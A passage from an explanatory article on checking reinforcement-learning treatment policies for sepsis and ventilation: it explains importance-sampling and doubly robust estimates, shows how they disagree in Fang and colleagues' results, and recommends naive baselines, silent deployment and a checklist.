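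Their results suggest that the code did use absolute values. For the policy that gave almost no vasopressor, sorting the signed differences would put the patients with the highest recorded doses first. Those patients were probably the sickest, so the score should be below 50%, but it was 59.85%. The policy with the learned cost scored 65.2% for vasopressors, so the policy that gave almost none achieved about two thirds of the learned-cost policy's lead over chance. Scoring a "no drug" policy first would have given readers a much better baseline than 50%.

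### Why two estimates can disagree

More formal methods reweight the records. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) gives more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would have been likely to choose:

$$\rho_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat{V}_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i\, G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}$$

Here π is the new policy, π_b is the doctors' policy and G_i is the total reward in patient i's record. The weight ρ_i is the product of one ratio per decision, so small differences compound. Suppose the new policy chooses each of a patient's 18 recorded treatments with probability 0.6, and the doctors with probability 0.5. The patient's weight is 1.2¹⁸, or about 27. If the new policy's probability is instead 0.4 for each of a second patient's 18 treatments, that patient's weight is 0.8¹⁸, or about 0.018. The first patient counts about 1,500 times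 as much as the second. In a sample with 10 patients of the first kind and 990 of the second, the estimate is about as reliable as a plain average over 11 patients.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) warns that such estimates may be unreliable when rewards are sparse or the policy differs greatly from the doctors'. They also depend on π_b, which researchers have to estimate from the records.

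The doubly robust (DR) estimator adds a model that predicts future reward. It works backwards from the end of each record:

$$\hat{V}_t = \hat{v}(s_t) + \rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma \hat{V}_{t+1} - \hat{q}(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The model predicts v̂, the new policy's value from state s_t onwards, and q̂, its value if the recorded action is taken first. The ratio ρ_t covers a single step, and the term in brackets corrects the model wherever the recorded outcome was better or worse than predicted. The estimator is "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the model or the ratios are right. If the policy's choices rarely match the doctors', most ratios are close to zero, so the model's prediction is hardly corrected. WIS then relies on the few patients whose treatment does match the policy. Both estimates can be badly wrong in this situation, and in different directions.

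Something like this may have happened in Fang and colleagues' sepsis results. The table shows nine of the ten policies they compared, and higher values are better:

| Policy | WIS | DR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the learned cost | **−3.51** | −3.08 |
| DQN | −3.79 | **−0.14** |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Alternating doses | −4.58 | −0.54 |
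| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −0.51 |

The policy with the learned cost ranks first of the ten by WIS and last by DR. Fang and colleagues mention the WIS result but don't discuss the DR one. The naive policies give reason to distrust both metrics, since random dosing beats three trained policies on WIS and giving everyone the maximum dose ranks second on DR. Three very different policies also have exactly the same WIS estimate of −4.58, which could easily happen if the same few patients, or even one, dominated all three averages.

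The DR column doesn't show that the learned cost produced the worst policy. Both methods estimate the same quantity, and their estimates differ by only 0.4 for this policy but by between 3 and 5.3 for the others in the table, so at least one estimate must be far off for each of those. The model behind DR may have overestimated the value of the other policies. Fang and colleagues don't include the average reward in the doctors' own records, which would have been a useful reference point because it can be calculated without an estimator.

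The ventilator results have a similar problem. The paper reports that its method outperforms the others on WIS, but a policy of always using the maximum settings scores 1.01, while the paper's policy scores 0.86. No clinician would accept maximum settings for every patient, so a metric that ranks that policy first shouldn't yet be used to choose between serious candidates.

Fang and colleagues took the idea of naive comparisons from *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination*, a 2024 position paper by Luo, Pan and colleagues. Luo and colleagues ran thousands of evaluations on sepsis data and found that the ranking of algorithms changed with the reward and the evaluation metric, and that random policies sometimes beat trained ones. Off-policy evaluation still seems useful for rejecting policies, but it seems reasonable to distrust any good score that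 a naive policy can match.

*Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), by Gottesman and several of the same colleagues, suggests asking whether the data include everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients really contribute to the estimate, and whether the policy will behave as intended on future patients. The number of contributing patients is easy to report alongside WIS. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020) describes how to find the recorded decisions that most affect an estimate, so that clinicians can check them. A doctor may quickly notice, for example, that the estimate depends on one patient's plainly wrong blood pressure reading.

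### Running silently beside human decisions

Silent operation is the last test before a policy affects anyone. The policy receives live data and records what it would do, while people make all the decisions without seeing its advice. For the cart, a human drives while the computer logs the steering commands it would have given. This catches faults that don't show up in old records, such as a laboratory result that is timestamped 9:00 but reaches the computer at 11:00.

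Clinicians can then review the largest disagreements, ideally without knowing which decision came from the policy. If the policy makes a dangerous recommendation once in 1,000 decisions, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At one decision every four hours, collecting that sample takes 500 patient-days. It takes longer if the dangerous recommendations all concern one rare kind of patient.

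Silent operation can't show what would have happened if someone had followed the advice. It also hides errors that build up, such as insulin doses that are always slightly too low, because the human's doses keep bringing the patient back into range. Only a good simulator or supervised use can reveal these errors. A policy that passes should therefore start with a person approving each action. A treatment policy also needs a randomised trial before anyone claims it saves lives.

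### A short checklist

1. Score current practice, inaction, maximum action and random action, and have experts rank them independently.
2. Convert the cost limit into hours, doses or events, and ask whether anyone would accept that amount.
3. Judge the trained policy by outcomes or measures that training didn't use.
4. Report each important group, the worst patient and the exact policy that will be installed.
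5. Test on new patients, sites or machines, with a standard controller for comparison.
6. If there is a shield, measure its prediction error in each group and how often it intervenes.
7. For estimates from records, report the naive policies, the doctors' own result and the effective number of patients, and investigate when methods disagree.
8. Run the policy silently, review its disagreements with people, and keep a person in charge when it first goes into use.
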